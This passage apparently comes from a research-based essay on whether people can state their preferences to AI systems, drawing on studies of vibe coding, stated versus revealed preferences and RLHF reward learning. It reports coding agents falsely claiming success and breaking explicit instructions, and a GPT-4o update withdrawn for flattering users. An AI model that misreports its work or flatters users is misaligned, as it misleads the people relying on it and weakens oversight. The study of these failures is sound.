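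Explaining the design to the AI was still a major bottleneck. One participant found it harder to explain a complex chart than to build it by hand. Nearly half of the participants switched at some point from words to something else, such as a sketch or a screenshot with the faulty part marked. The hardest things to describe were movements and responses, such as what should happen when someone drags a box around a group of points.

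A person can therefore know exactly what result they want and still be unable to describe it in a prompt. Complaints about prompting may come from people like this or from people who don't yet know what they want, and the survey figure of 43.6% includes both groups. They also need different remedies. Ruth could circle the part of a screen that looks wrong to her, but that method can't convey a decision about Tom's privacy that she hasn't made.

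### Disappointments with other causes

Much of what goes wrong in vibe coding comes from faulty code, not from the person's wishes. A flawless human programmer who was given Ruth's three requirements and asked no questions might also have started the month on the first or shown her the jeweller's bill. But that programmer would not have made the coding errors of counting a refund as spending or leaving the couple's records open to anyone who guessed the web address.

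In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to sort these complaints. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what a coding agent had done, and kept 16,118 episodes that the conversation clearly supported. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer intended in 27%, misreported its own work (such as by falsely claiming success) in 23%, and wrote faulty code in 18%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

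Of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer, 44% involved a gap in the request. In one, a developer who wanted separate pages to click through asked for pagination and got a page that loaded more items as the reader scrolled. Multiplying 44% by the share of episodes that involved a misreading suggests that about 12% of all episodes had both problems. Far more of the recorded friction came from agents that ignored what developers had said plainly.

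That 12% doesn't measure how often people lack a preference. The developer in the pagination case knew what he wanted but hadn't said so. Tang and colleagues counted only breaches of what developers asked for or intended, and excluded preferences, desires and values because chat logs give no reliable evidence of them. People who see a working feature and realise they want something else may ask for it without complaining, and those who lose interest close the window without leaving an objection to count. The model was also less reliable at labelling causes than at labelling most other things, matching the experts' labels 72% of the time.

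Abandoned projects are even harder to study. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 132 accounts of vibe coding from blogs, forums and articles. Of these, 64% were about quick success, 13% about repeated struggles with prompts, 11% about breakdown or abandonment, and only 2% about confusion or misunderstanding. The people who gave up blamed code that had become too buggy or too complex to repair. The review probably undercounts projects that people finished and then found they didn't need, because people usually publish accounts when they have a more interesting story to tell.

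Insecure code is a separate case because it may not disappoint anyone for a long time. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security checker on code that developers had saved and found that vibe-coded work introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that 96% of vibe-coded applications were web applications and that some were running where attackers could reach them. Ruth certainly wants to keep strangers out of her accounts and would say so if asked, though a competent builder wouldn't need to ask. But she judges the app by using it, and an app with no protection can look exactly like a safe one.

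Poor maintenance is more closely tied to people not yet knowing what they want. In the review by Siddeeq and colleagues, 34 of the 55 better-quality sources that reported how short-term productivity changed said it improved. Of the 19 that reported how long-term maintenance effort changed, 15 said it got worse. These counts do not measure the size of any effect. *Where Did the Variability Go?* warns that generated programs may contain none of the settings and options that let people adapt ordinary software. Changing such a program would mean generating it again.

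A person who knew at the start everything they wanted would suffer less from this, because they would ask for fewer changes. Ruth decides in the third month that unspent money should carry over. If the agent changes the calculation and breaks the category totals, she will rightly say that the app is full of bugs. She would have avoided this bug if she had known in the first month what she wanted.

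### What experienced people bring

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

Anthropic used a language model to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Anthropic called a session a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed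 without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

These results fit Fischhoff's view that people are more likely to have settled values on matters they have dealt with before. An accountant has already met the awkward case at the end of the month and knows how she wants to treat it, so her table has fewer blank rows than Ruth's. But the comparison is partly circular. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A person with unsettled wishes would give vague directions and so look like a novice, whatever they knew about the subject. Anthropic also left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal, which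 may be where unformed preferences are most common. And the company couldn't see what happened after the sessions, so some that it counted as successes may have produced apps that nobody opened again.

### Writing the whole specification first

The traditional remedy is to write a complete specification before building anything. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) studied 134 social media posts and interviewed 11 people about vibe coding. They found that some practitioners recommend a version of this remedy. These practitioners think through the features and structure, sometimes with an AI's help, before asking for code. One had found planning boring until he wasted more than 37 hours fixing an AI's mistakes.

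*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary school teacher who wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, then tested the result and corrected the bugs. She did all of this in Romanian, so she needed neither English nor a programming language. The app addressed a problem that she and her colleagues had at work, and someone who has organised school trips is likely to know about permission slips and late payments. This is one case, and the teacher co-wrote the paper, but it shows that the method can work for a person who knows the task well.

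A specification would help Ruth with the first four rows of her table. Writing one would probably remind her about payday and cash, and a good template would include a question about rent. It would also give her something to check the app against. This is useful because Tang and colleagues found that agents often break explicit instructions, and Sun and colleagues saw agents undo earlier requirements while carrying out later ones.

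The template would help less with the tacit rows, where Ruth could write only "not too many categories", and it could do harm with the last four. If it asks whether to split costs equally or by income, Ruth will answer. Her answer may be a constructed preference, but it will appear in the document as if it were as settled as the date of payday. The agent, and perhaps Ruth, will then treat a later change as a departure from what she wanted.

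Brooks, like Swartout and Balzer, would object that Ruth could never finish the specification, however careful she was. The recordings support this on a small scale, since the programmer who had planned everything, down to how to charge customers, still changed features once he saw them. *Software as Content* (2026) similarly criticizes vibe coding for requiring users to have an idea of the product before the conversation begins. Ruth could still write a shorter specification that states what she knows and marks the other questions as open. The agent would then have to make the parts that depend on those questions easy to change.

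### Building something cheap and trying it

The main alternative is a prototype, a rough version that people can learn from and then throw away. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt had seven teams write the same small program. Four teams began with a full specification and three with a prototype. The programs performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and needed 45% less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but somewhat less robust, with somewhat fewer features. The teams that wrote specifications had more coherent designs.

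With so few teams, the percentages are only rough estimates. But the pattern makes sense, because preferences about ease of use are often tacit.

Prototypes were once so expensive that a customer might get only one. Ruth can now get three in a morning, with five, ten and twenty categories, and enter yesterday's shopping in each. She should quickly find out how many categories she wants. The prototypes don't have to be finished products. One of the programmers in the recordings told the AI to leave out the payment system for now and make a design with dummy data, so that he could look at the pages first.

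To find out what she prefers, she and Tom would have to use the app for a few weeks with their real purchases, because she can't learn from invented figures how it feels when Tom can see what she spent on lunch. The trial would need to include the end of a month, when the question of leftover money first arises. It would also help to try more than one arrangement, such as a fortnight with everything visible and a fortnight with private purchases allowed. Judging several versions can itself change the standard a person judges by, which is known as criteria drift.

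A vibe-coded prototype causes trouble because it looks finished. Sarkar and Drosos note that a working program appears so early that prototyping and production merge, and the first version may set the direction of the whole project. Unlike a paper sketch, Ruth's first spending app can hold her bank details, and after a month it will contain all her records. She then has a good reason to keep it, even if it is insecure and she now knows that she wants something different. She would do better to decide before the trial to throw the app away afterward, and to keep a plain copy of her records for the next one.

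### What better models have changed

People seem to have less to repair with newer models. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in the seven months to April 2026. This may be partly because people started using the tool for other things, since writing and data analysis roughly doubled over the same period. Tang and colleagues also found that developers objected less often over time, though a growing share of their objections concerned instructions the AI broke and false reports. Several experts in Sun and colleagues' study said they no longer needed to give step-by-step instructions.

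In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected up to September 2026, users pushed back against coding agents in 45.7% of turns, and the agents rarely stopped to ask what the user meant.

A better model could correctly guess more of Ruth's unstated preferences. For example, it might infer that her month starts on the 25th because two salaries arrive then. It could also produce good drafts faster, which would help with her tacit preferences. But even a model with no bugs would have to either show Ruth the payment to the jeweller or hide it, and she had no view on that for it to guess when she typed her request.

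## Do people's typed preferences match what they choose?

Ruth typed that she wanted to see spending by category, but once she has the app, how she uses it will also be evidence of what she wants. If she checks the weekly total every morning and never opens the categories, an AI system trying to improve the app will have conflicting evidence. In several recent experiments, researchers collected people's stated preferences along with their choices or ratings, and tested which better predicted what the same people chose next.

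### Describing a choice and making it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran the most direct test. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum and a good chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and could look back at their choices while writing. Afterward, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. The agents' decisions could affect people's bonus payments, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

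One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted the new choices. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. A copy given no information about the person was still right 65% of the time, because some lotteries are better than others for almost anybody. The choices therefore improved accuracy by nine percentage points and the instructions by six. Over 13 lotteries, that three-point difference amounts to less than half a correct prediction.

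Two answers to hard questions, such as those where the lotteries paid similar amounts on average, were enough to match the instructions. Two answers to easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

A third type of question also worked. Take a choice between a certain $20 and an 80% chance of $30, followed by a choice between a 25% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $30. (The odds are from the experiment and the prizes are invented.) The second choice divides every chance of winning by four, so the standard economic theory of risk predicts that anyone who takes the certain $20 will also take the 25% chance. Many people switch. For people who showed no inconsistencies of this kind, the agent that had their instructions and the agent that had their choices were about equally accurate. Each inconsistency, up to a maximum of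 four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. A rule like "pick the higher average" is easy to write down, but someone who likes certainty and gambles when nothing is certain may never have noticed the pattern.

Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions for each person from that person's 13 choices. An agent that read only these instructions scored 73%, which was not statistically different from the score of the agent that had the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as people's own and used words such as "expected" and "value" more often, while people wrote more often about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. The result shows that a page of English can hold most of the useful information in 13 choices, and that people left this information out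 of their own instructions. It doesn't show that people can state their preferences, because Claude was summarizing what they had done. The writer's skill also mattered, since GPT-5.4 scored 71% when it made predictions from its own instructions and 74% when it used Claude's.

People also had to choose which agent should act for them, the one given their choices or the one given their instructions. Excluding those for whom the two did equally well, 56% picked the better agent, which is not reliably different from chance. Most were trying to pick well, since 82% chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were wrong. Those who picked the agent given their instructions expected it to do better, when on average it did worse, and those who picked the other agent overestimated its advantage. They had to decide before seeing the second set of lotteries,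 so they had no results to go by, and a difference of half a question would have been hard to notice anyway.

The design gives choices an advantage over typed preferences because it scores both by how well they predict further choices, and earlier choices between lotteries are the same kind of task as later ones. If people focus on the odds when choosing and on the prizes when pricing, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found, then 13 choices will predict a fourteenth well but might badly predict the price they would put on a lottery. Ellis and Huang note that when words and choices diverge for other reasons, such as a weakness for immediate rewards, it may be unclear which expresses the true preference.

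### Wanting facts and rewarding length

Chatbot answers can differ in many more ways than lotteries, which differ only in a few numbers shown on the screen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied such answers using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was that an AI system be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held several conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening message and the participant rated every answer. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

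Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. An answer that was one standard deviation longer than the others (a typical amount of variation) was rated about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings also went with higher ratings, and refusals with lower ones.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. One method counted features of the text, such as numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On average across seven such counts, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't favour answers with higher counts any more than other people did. The other method used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model's answers were. By that measure, there was a clear match. For example, people who cared more about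 factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. The association disappeared when Chen and colleagues deliberately paired a person's priority for one quality with the models' reputation for another.

A count of numbers and capital letters is a poor measure of whether an answer is factual, since a false story about Napoleon in 1812 would score well on it. The first result may therefore reflect the flaws of the count more than the participants' preferences. Even so, people seem to have an idea of the qualities they value without knowing which features of a text make them think it has those qualities. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who asks for facts and then rewards length may see no inconsistency, but a reward model fitted to their ratings could learn to score longer answers higher whether or not they contained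 more facts.

More specific requests predicted people's ratings better. Participants who wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight when rating other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, although their automatic search caught only about a fifth of such requests. People's relative priorities among the seven broad qualities did not detectably improve this prediction. A system should therefore learn more by asking Ruth whether she wants her monthly summary on one screen than by asking how much she values clarity.

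None of this personal information helped much in predicting which answer a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical method, still with no personal information, added 1.11. People differed in lasting ways, especially in their taste for length. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, and estimates of a person's tastes from one half of their conversations had almost no relation to estimates from the other half. The answers were also short and came from 2023 models, so personal taste may matter more when responses are longer and more varied.

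### A reader's taste in prose

Longer records from each person seem to help. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers answered a survey about their reading and then chose between 100 pairs of passages, each about 150 words. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poems and online stories, and language models wrote some of them. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance.

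A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's remaining choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. A similar model trained on majority votes predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time. Adding the survey answers to a model that used only the reader's own choices did not reliably improve its predictions.

The 75.8% figure is probably too high. After every round of training, Chung and colleagues tested the model on about ten held-out pairs, and they kept the best result from each run, which lets chance raise the score. The majority-vote test used about 200 pairs at a time, so chance affected it less. The real advantage of knowing an individual's taste is therefore likely to be smaller than eight points. A simpler method, showing a language model five of the reader's choices and asking it to predict the next ones, scored only 55% to 56%.

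The survey also asked readers about their taste in books, whereas they went on to judge 150-word fragments. Someone may enjoy crime novels and value a gripping plot, but a fragment that short has hardly any plot. Similarly, knowing that the brother likes dry humour does little to settle how the second paragraph of his speech should begin. We might learn more about his taste from his choices between fifteen pairs of openings, if he had the patience to read them.

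### What people believe is driving them

People can also be wrong about their reasons when the question and the choice concern the same thing. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of invented emails and asked which they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Across 750 comparisons, people tended to want help with replies that took effort, while urgency made no difference on average. When they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

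Lai and colleagues then built simple rules to predict the choices. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly worse than a rule that weighted all four factors equally (58.9%). A rule based on what people had chosen, with no weight on urgency and 55% on effort, was right 61.3% of the time.

The misjudgement may have been smaller than it looks from these numbers. People ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average positions of 2.06 and 2.18, but the first rule gave them weights of 40% and 30%. The best rule's weights came from the same comparisons it was then used to predict. The study used only 16 different emails, and an average of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. People seemed keener on help with routine urgent requests than with unfamiliar ones, although the study was too small to confirm this.

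Better evidence of a mistake is that people's explanations changed over time. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they wrote as they made each choice, but in 66% of the accounts they wrote at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember because they are stressful, and that "it helps me meet deadlines" sounds more professional than "it saves me from thinking". Like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, these workers may have given the explanation that seemed most reasonable.

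### One word for several wishes

People's words and choices can also seem not to match because the listener has misunderstood the words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read what all 1,500 original PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

Most of these people wrote only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Of those who explained themselves, some wanted every side of a question so they could make up their own minds, some wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, and some wanted the system to say things that were unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress. People in all three groups could have typed "be truthful" and still disagreed about which answer was best. If a parent asks whether children should have smartphones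 at eleven, an answer that gives the view of most paediatricians would satisfy those who want expert consensus, but those who want every side might find it one-sided, and those who want unpopular views might find it timid.

People disagreed about other requests. Of those who mentioned how human an AI system should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human and 33% objected. These percentages are approximate, because two people who independently sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately. Many people also attached conditions, such as that the system should never sound human unless asked to. Such conditions are hard to infer from choices, because picking one answer over another doesn't show what the person would have picked in a different situation.

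This affects how to interpret the factuality result, because counting numbers and capital letters measures one idea of what "factual" means. A participant who wanted to hear all sides did not ask for that kind of factuality.

### Giving the words to a model

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and checked whether they still agreed with the descriptions they had written. 92% endorsed their old descriptions, though nearly half made some edits, mostly small ones. Over the same period, the share of the group using AI daily rose from 5% to 32%. However, someone could keep endorsing a description as general as "honest and clear" while their taste in actual answers changed.

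Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard model. The second had a description of the participant in its instructions, which gave either facts such as their age and occupation, or those facts plus a summary of their earlier statements and ratings. The researchers had trained the third on ratings from all PRISM participants together, and the fourth on the same ratings with an adjustment for each participant's own ratings.

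After seeing one response from each model, people chose the individually adjusted model in 31.8% of trials, the model trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the standard model in 22.0% and the model given the user's written description in 17.7%. Adding the description made the model less popular than the standard one, but it also made the answers shorter, and most of the gap disappeared once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length. The result doesn't show that people's descriptions were wrong, because a small model may have made poor use of them.

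The experiment also shows that different measures of what people choose often disagree. Kirk and colleagues recorded explicit judgements (ratings, rankings and the price people said they would pay) and behaviour (which model people spoke to first and how much they wrote to each). A person's ratings and prices favoured the same model 72% of the time, but the explicit judgements agreed with the behaviour only about 30% to 39% of the time, when chance would give about 25%. Even a person's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations, given one after the other, gave the same favourite in only 69% of trials. Anyone designing a system to follow revealed preferences therefore has to decide which behaviour it should follow.

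### The bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how behaviour could mislead a company that sincerely wants to please its users. In its example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their model divides a person watching a stream of items, such as short videos, into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self takes over with probability *p* and the person watches another without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Videos are worth *v* on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Watching any video also means giving up *W*,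 the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

On average, the reflective self wants 1 / (1 − *q*) videos. After that, the impulsive self adds an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) more before the person manages to stop. If the person keeps watching for as long as the reflective self is interested, the value of a session is:

value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

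Suppose a wanted video is worth 2 and the time it takes to watch is worth 1. The company can change its app by offering either better videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer or more gripping ones that the impulsive self can't resist.

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
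| Better | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes raise the average session from six videos to nine, so a company that measures only viewing time would rate them equally, even though one makes the person much better off and the other removes most of the benefit. If the company raises *p* further, to 0.9, the impulsive self adds nine videos and the value of a full session falls to −4. The reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, will then stop opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

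The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets a lost evening, but the modellers chose to make it, and the viewing records can't confirm it. The office workers' reflective accounts were arguably the less accurate ones, coloured by what sounds respectable. Someone may say they want to watch documentaries but watch comedy instead, and comedy may be the better choice. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly point out that content can appeal to impulse without doing harm, just as a host can safely refill the salad when guests keep eating it.

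### When people reward flattery

Another reason to distrust behaviour, besides impulse, is that people reward wrong answers that please them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company soon explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

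Participants in PRISM-X showed a milder form of the same taste. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score the responses for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unearned praise. The models they had trained on people's ratings scored half a point higher than the others on a ten-point scale. After allowing for length and other traits, responses that scored one point higher for sycophancy received ratings about 2.3 points higher out of 100. People rewarded specific, useful detail about twice as strongly as sycophancy.

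Because nobody varied the flattery deliberately, people may have preferred the more flattering responses for other reasons that the scoring didn't capture. But the finding is consistent with earlier work by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them.

Suppose the brother shows his draft to an AI system, which calls it moving and very funny. He believes the praise and gives the answer a thumbs-up. The jokes are weak, but he won't find out until the guests fail to laugh. Asking him again in a calmer moment, the usual way to correct for impulse, would not change his rating, because it rests on a false belief that the AI system gave him.

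### When to trust words and when to trust choices

Typed preferences deserve more weight when they concern something that rarely comes up, such as the sister's first marriage, or when they set limits and exceptions, such as "never send anything without asking me". They also did well in these studies when they were about something a person can see, like the length of an answer. If someone says they want to spend less time on an app, their long sessions are weak evidence against that preference, because long sessions are what they are complaining about.

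Choices should get more weight for matters of taste and for trade-offs, where people know which option they like but have trouble stating a rule. The choices have to be hard enough that people with different preferences choose differently, and the person has to be able to judge the options. Ruth can tell at a glance which of two screens is easier to read, but her choice between two pieces of security code would be very little evidence of what she wants.

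When a person's instructions conflict with their choices, what happens now depends partly on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's choices and their instructions. When these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The person did not get to decide which the agent followed. Participants in PRISM-X were much more comfortable with systems that learned from their ratings and stated wishes than with systems that inferred things from their chat history or personality, so many people would probably rather hear about a conflict than have a system resolve it without telling them.

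In all of these experiments, success means predicting a choice, usually one the person makes within the hour. That is a fair test when the person already has a preference. But Ruth and Tom have never decided whether to split their costs equally or by income. If Ruth types "equally" and then picks the equal split on the next screen, her words and choice will match, but she may still change her mind when she sees what is left in each of their accounts at the end of the month.

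## Can a reward be built from people's reactions to examples?

Ruth could not say how many spending categories she wanted, but after a morning of using the twenty-category version she would know that twenty was too many. People can often recognise a good result that they could not have described, and developers have built a training method on this ability. A person reacts to examples without having to write a rule, and a program works out a reward function that would explain those reactions.

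### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Their most striking example is a simulated hopping robot that learned to do backflips. A person can't easily show such a robot how to move its joints, and it was unclear how anyone would write a rule that rewarded a good backflip. The method repeats four steps:

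1. The robot moves about, at first more or less at random, and the program records it.
2. The program shows a person two clips, each one or two seconds long. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
3. The program fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, so that the clips people preferred tend to get higher totals.
4. The program trains the robot to increase the reward model's numbers. The robot's behaviour changes, which provides new clips to compare.

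The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues also tried the method on eight standard robotics tasks, hiding each task's existing reward from the program. With 700 comparisons from a person, the robots did almost as well as those trained on the hidden reward. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people's comparisons were much more consistent. The approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it to train chatbots.

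The researchers who judged the backflip clips already knew what a backflip was. In the standard tasks, the hired judges first read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal. The experiments therefore show that a program can learn a standard that people already have but can't easily turn into a rule. The brother probably has a standard like this for tone, but he doesn't yet have one for mentioning his father.

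### One comparison in numbers

To fit the reward model, the program needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives two options the scores *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is:

P(first) = exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the brother's tender opening a score of 1 and his funny opening a score of 2, and he picks the tender one. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(2) about 7.39, the predicted chance of that choice was 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 27%.

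The program's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Here that is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. If he had picked the funny opening, as predicted, the error would have been only 0.31. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the error. If the adjustment raises the tender opening's score to 1.4 and lowers the funny one's to 1.6, the predicted chance of his choosing the tender opening rises to 45% and the error falls to 0.80. Because the reward model is a neural network, the same adjustment also changes the scores of similar openings, which is how a few hundred comparisons can produce a score for drafts that nobody has judged.

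People sometimes press the wrong button, and the basic formula handles this badly. When two options' scores differ by 10, it predicts that a person will choose the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 tries, so a single slip would cause a large error. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the predicted chance of a slip to about 5%.

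The formula uses only the difference between the scores, and it treats inconsistent choices as a sign that the difference is small. If the brother picks the tender opening half the times he sees the pair, the reward model will learn to score both openings the same. This would happen whether he found them equally good, had no ranking of them or changed his mind halfway through. Christiano and colleagues let people say they could not compare two clips, but the program left those answers out of its data, and the reward model still scored both clips.

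### Judging examples can change the standard

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who build products with language models try to state what counts as a good output. They used a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs good or bad, and searches for automatic checks whose results match those marks. Their task was to get a model to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

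Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only while grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a kind of mistake they had not thought of, while others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of the latter group at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model made this mistake, both wanted to accept an output if most of its items were proper nouns.

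Another participant noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two people had chosen to grade some outputs before writing any criteria, and both found this helpful. Still, people kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier marks.

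Drift causes trouble for a program that learns from the marks. If someone rejects an output in the first five minutes and accepts a very similar one half an hour later, under a looser standard, the program receives two conflicting judgements with nothing to show that the second replaced the first. Asking people to be consistent can make this worse. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier marks, without believing that it was bad. Those marks would look reliable, but they recorded a standard that the participant had given up.

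Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria even if they had had longer than about an hour, because the criteria adapted to whatever the model produced, and a new model or instruction would produce something else. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising points that the law had not settled. The evidence for this is thin, because the study was small, few people went through the process more than once, and the researchers had supplied the task. Someone sorting tweets for a stranger has had little reason to form a view on hashtags, so people's criteria might drift less when they judge work they have done for years.

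### Are the new criteria real?

The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that they had never needed perfection, or they may have lowered their standard to suit a mediocre model. An observer could not tell which had happened, and the two people might not know either.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, give some reason to worry about the second possibility. They collected criteria for judging answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching from experts, ordinary users and five language models. All three groups wrote criteria after reading only the request, and again after reading an answer. The criteria changed between the two stages, which confirmed the earlier finding. The criteria also became more alike, because all three groups began writing about features present in the answer.

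Experts still wrote criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users in response to gaps. The language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could produce criteria that fit a flawed answer and so reinforce its flaws. Experts also wrote many of their criteria when they read the request, before there was an answer to influence them. A dietitian, for example, already knows what advice would be dangerous for a diabetic patient.

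One way to test whether a criterion is more than a reaction is to show two groups different examples and see whether they end up with the same standard. Ariely and colleagues ran a similar test with prices for listening to an unpleasant noise, and the groups' prices did not converge. Shankar and colleagues' participants all worked from the same 100 tweets, so that study can't show whether different examples would have led them to different standards. Ruth could try a small version of the test on herself. If she sees a weekly chart in a prototype and decides the app needs one, she could use a version without it for a fortnight and notice whether she misses it.

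### What does "better" mean in the question?

Even someone with a fixed standard can answer a comparison in more than one way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught all participants the same scoring rules for a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The participants then saw pairs of short routes and said which they preferred.

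Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one clip it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, so it scores −3 + 2 = −1. In another it makes three moves straight towards the goal and scores −3. The first clip earned more points, but its vehicle is now nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most −1 − 9 + 50 = 40, while the vehicle in the second can finish with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44. Which clip is better depends on whether "better" means more points so far, which favours the first, or good decisions, which favours the second.

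The formula Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people judge a clip by the points earned in it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people given no special guidance tended to judge by the quality of the decisions. A program built on the wrong assumption can learn a poor reward from sensible answers.

The researchers then tried to change how people answered. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each of three groups, they displayed beside each clip either the points earned or the points lost through bad decisions. They did not tell people to use these numbers, but people's choices shifted towards the number shown. In another experiment, with ten people per group, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. This training also shifted people's choices, but only the training in counting points carried over to a different game. The researchers suspect that the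 other calculation tired people out.

Finally, they changed only the wording of the question. This also shifted people's answers, though the effect was statistically clear only for some ways of judging and in some versions of the game. Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so even a modest effect is useful to a developer. A developer who has not thought about the wording may be shifting people's answers by accident.

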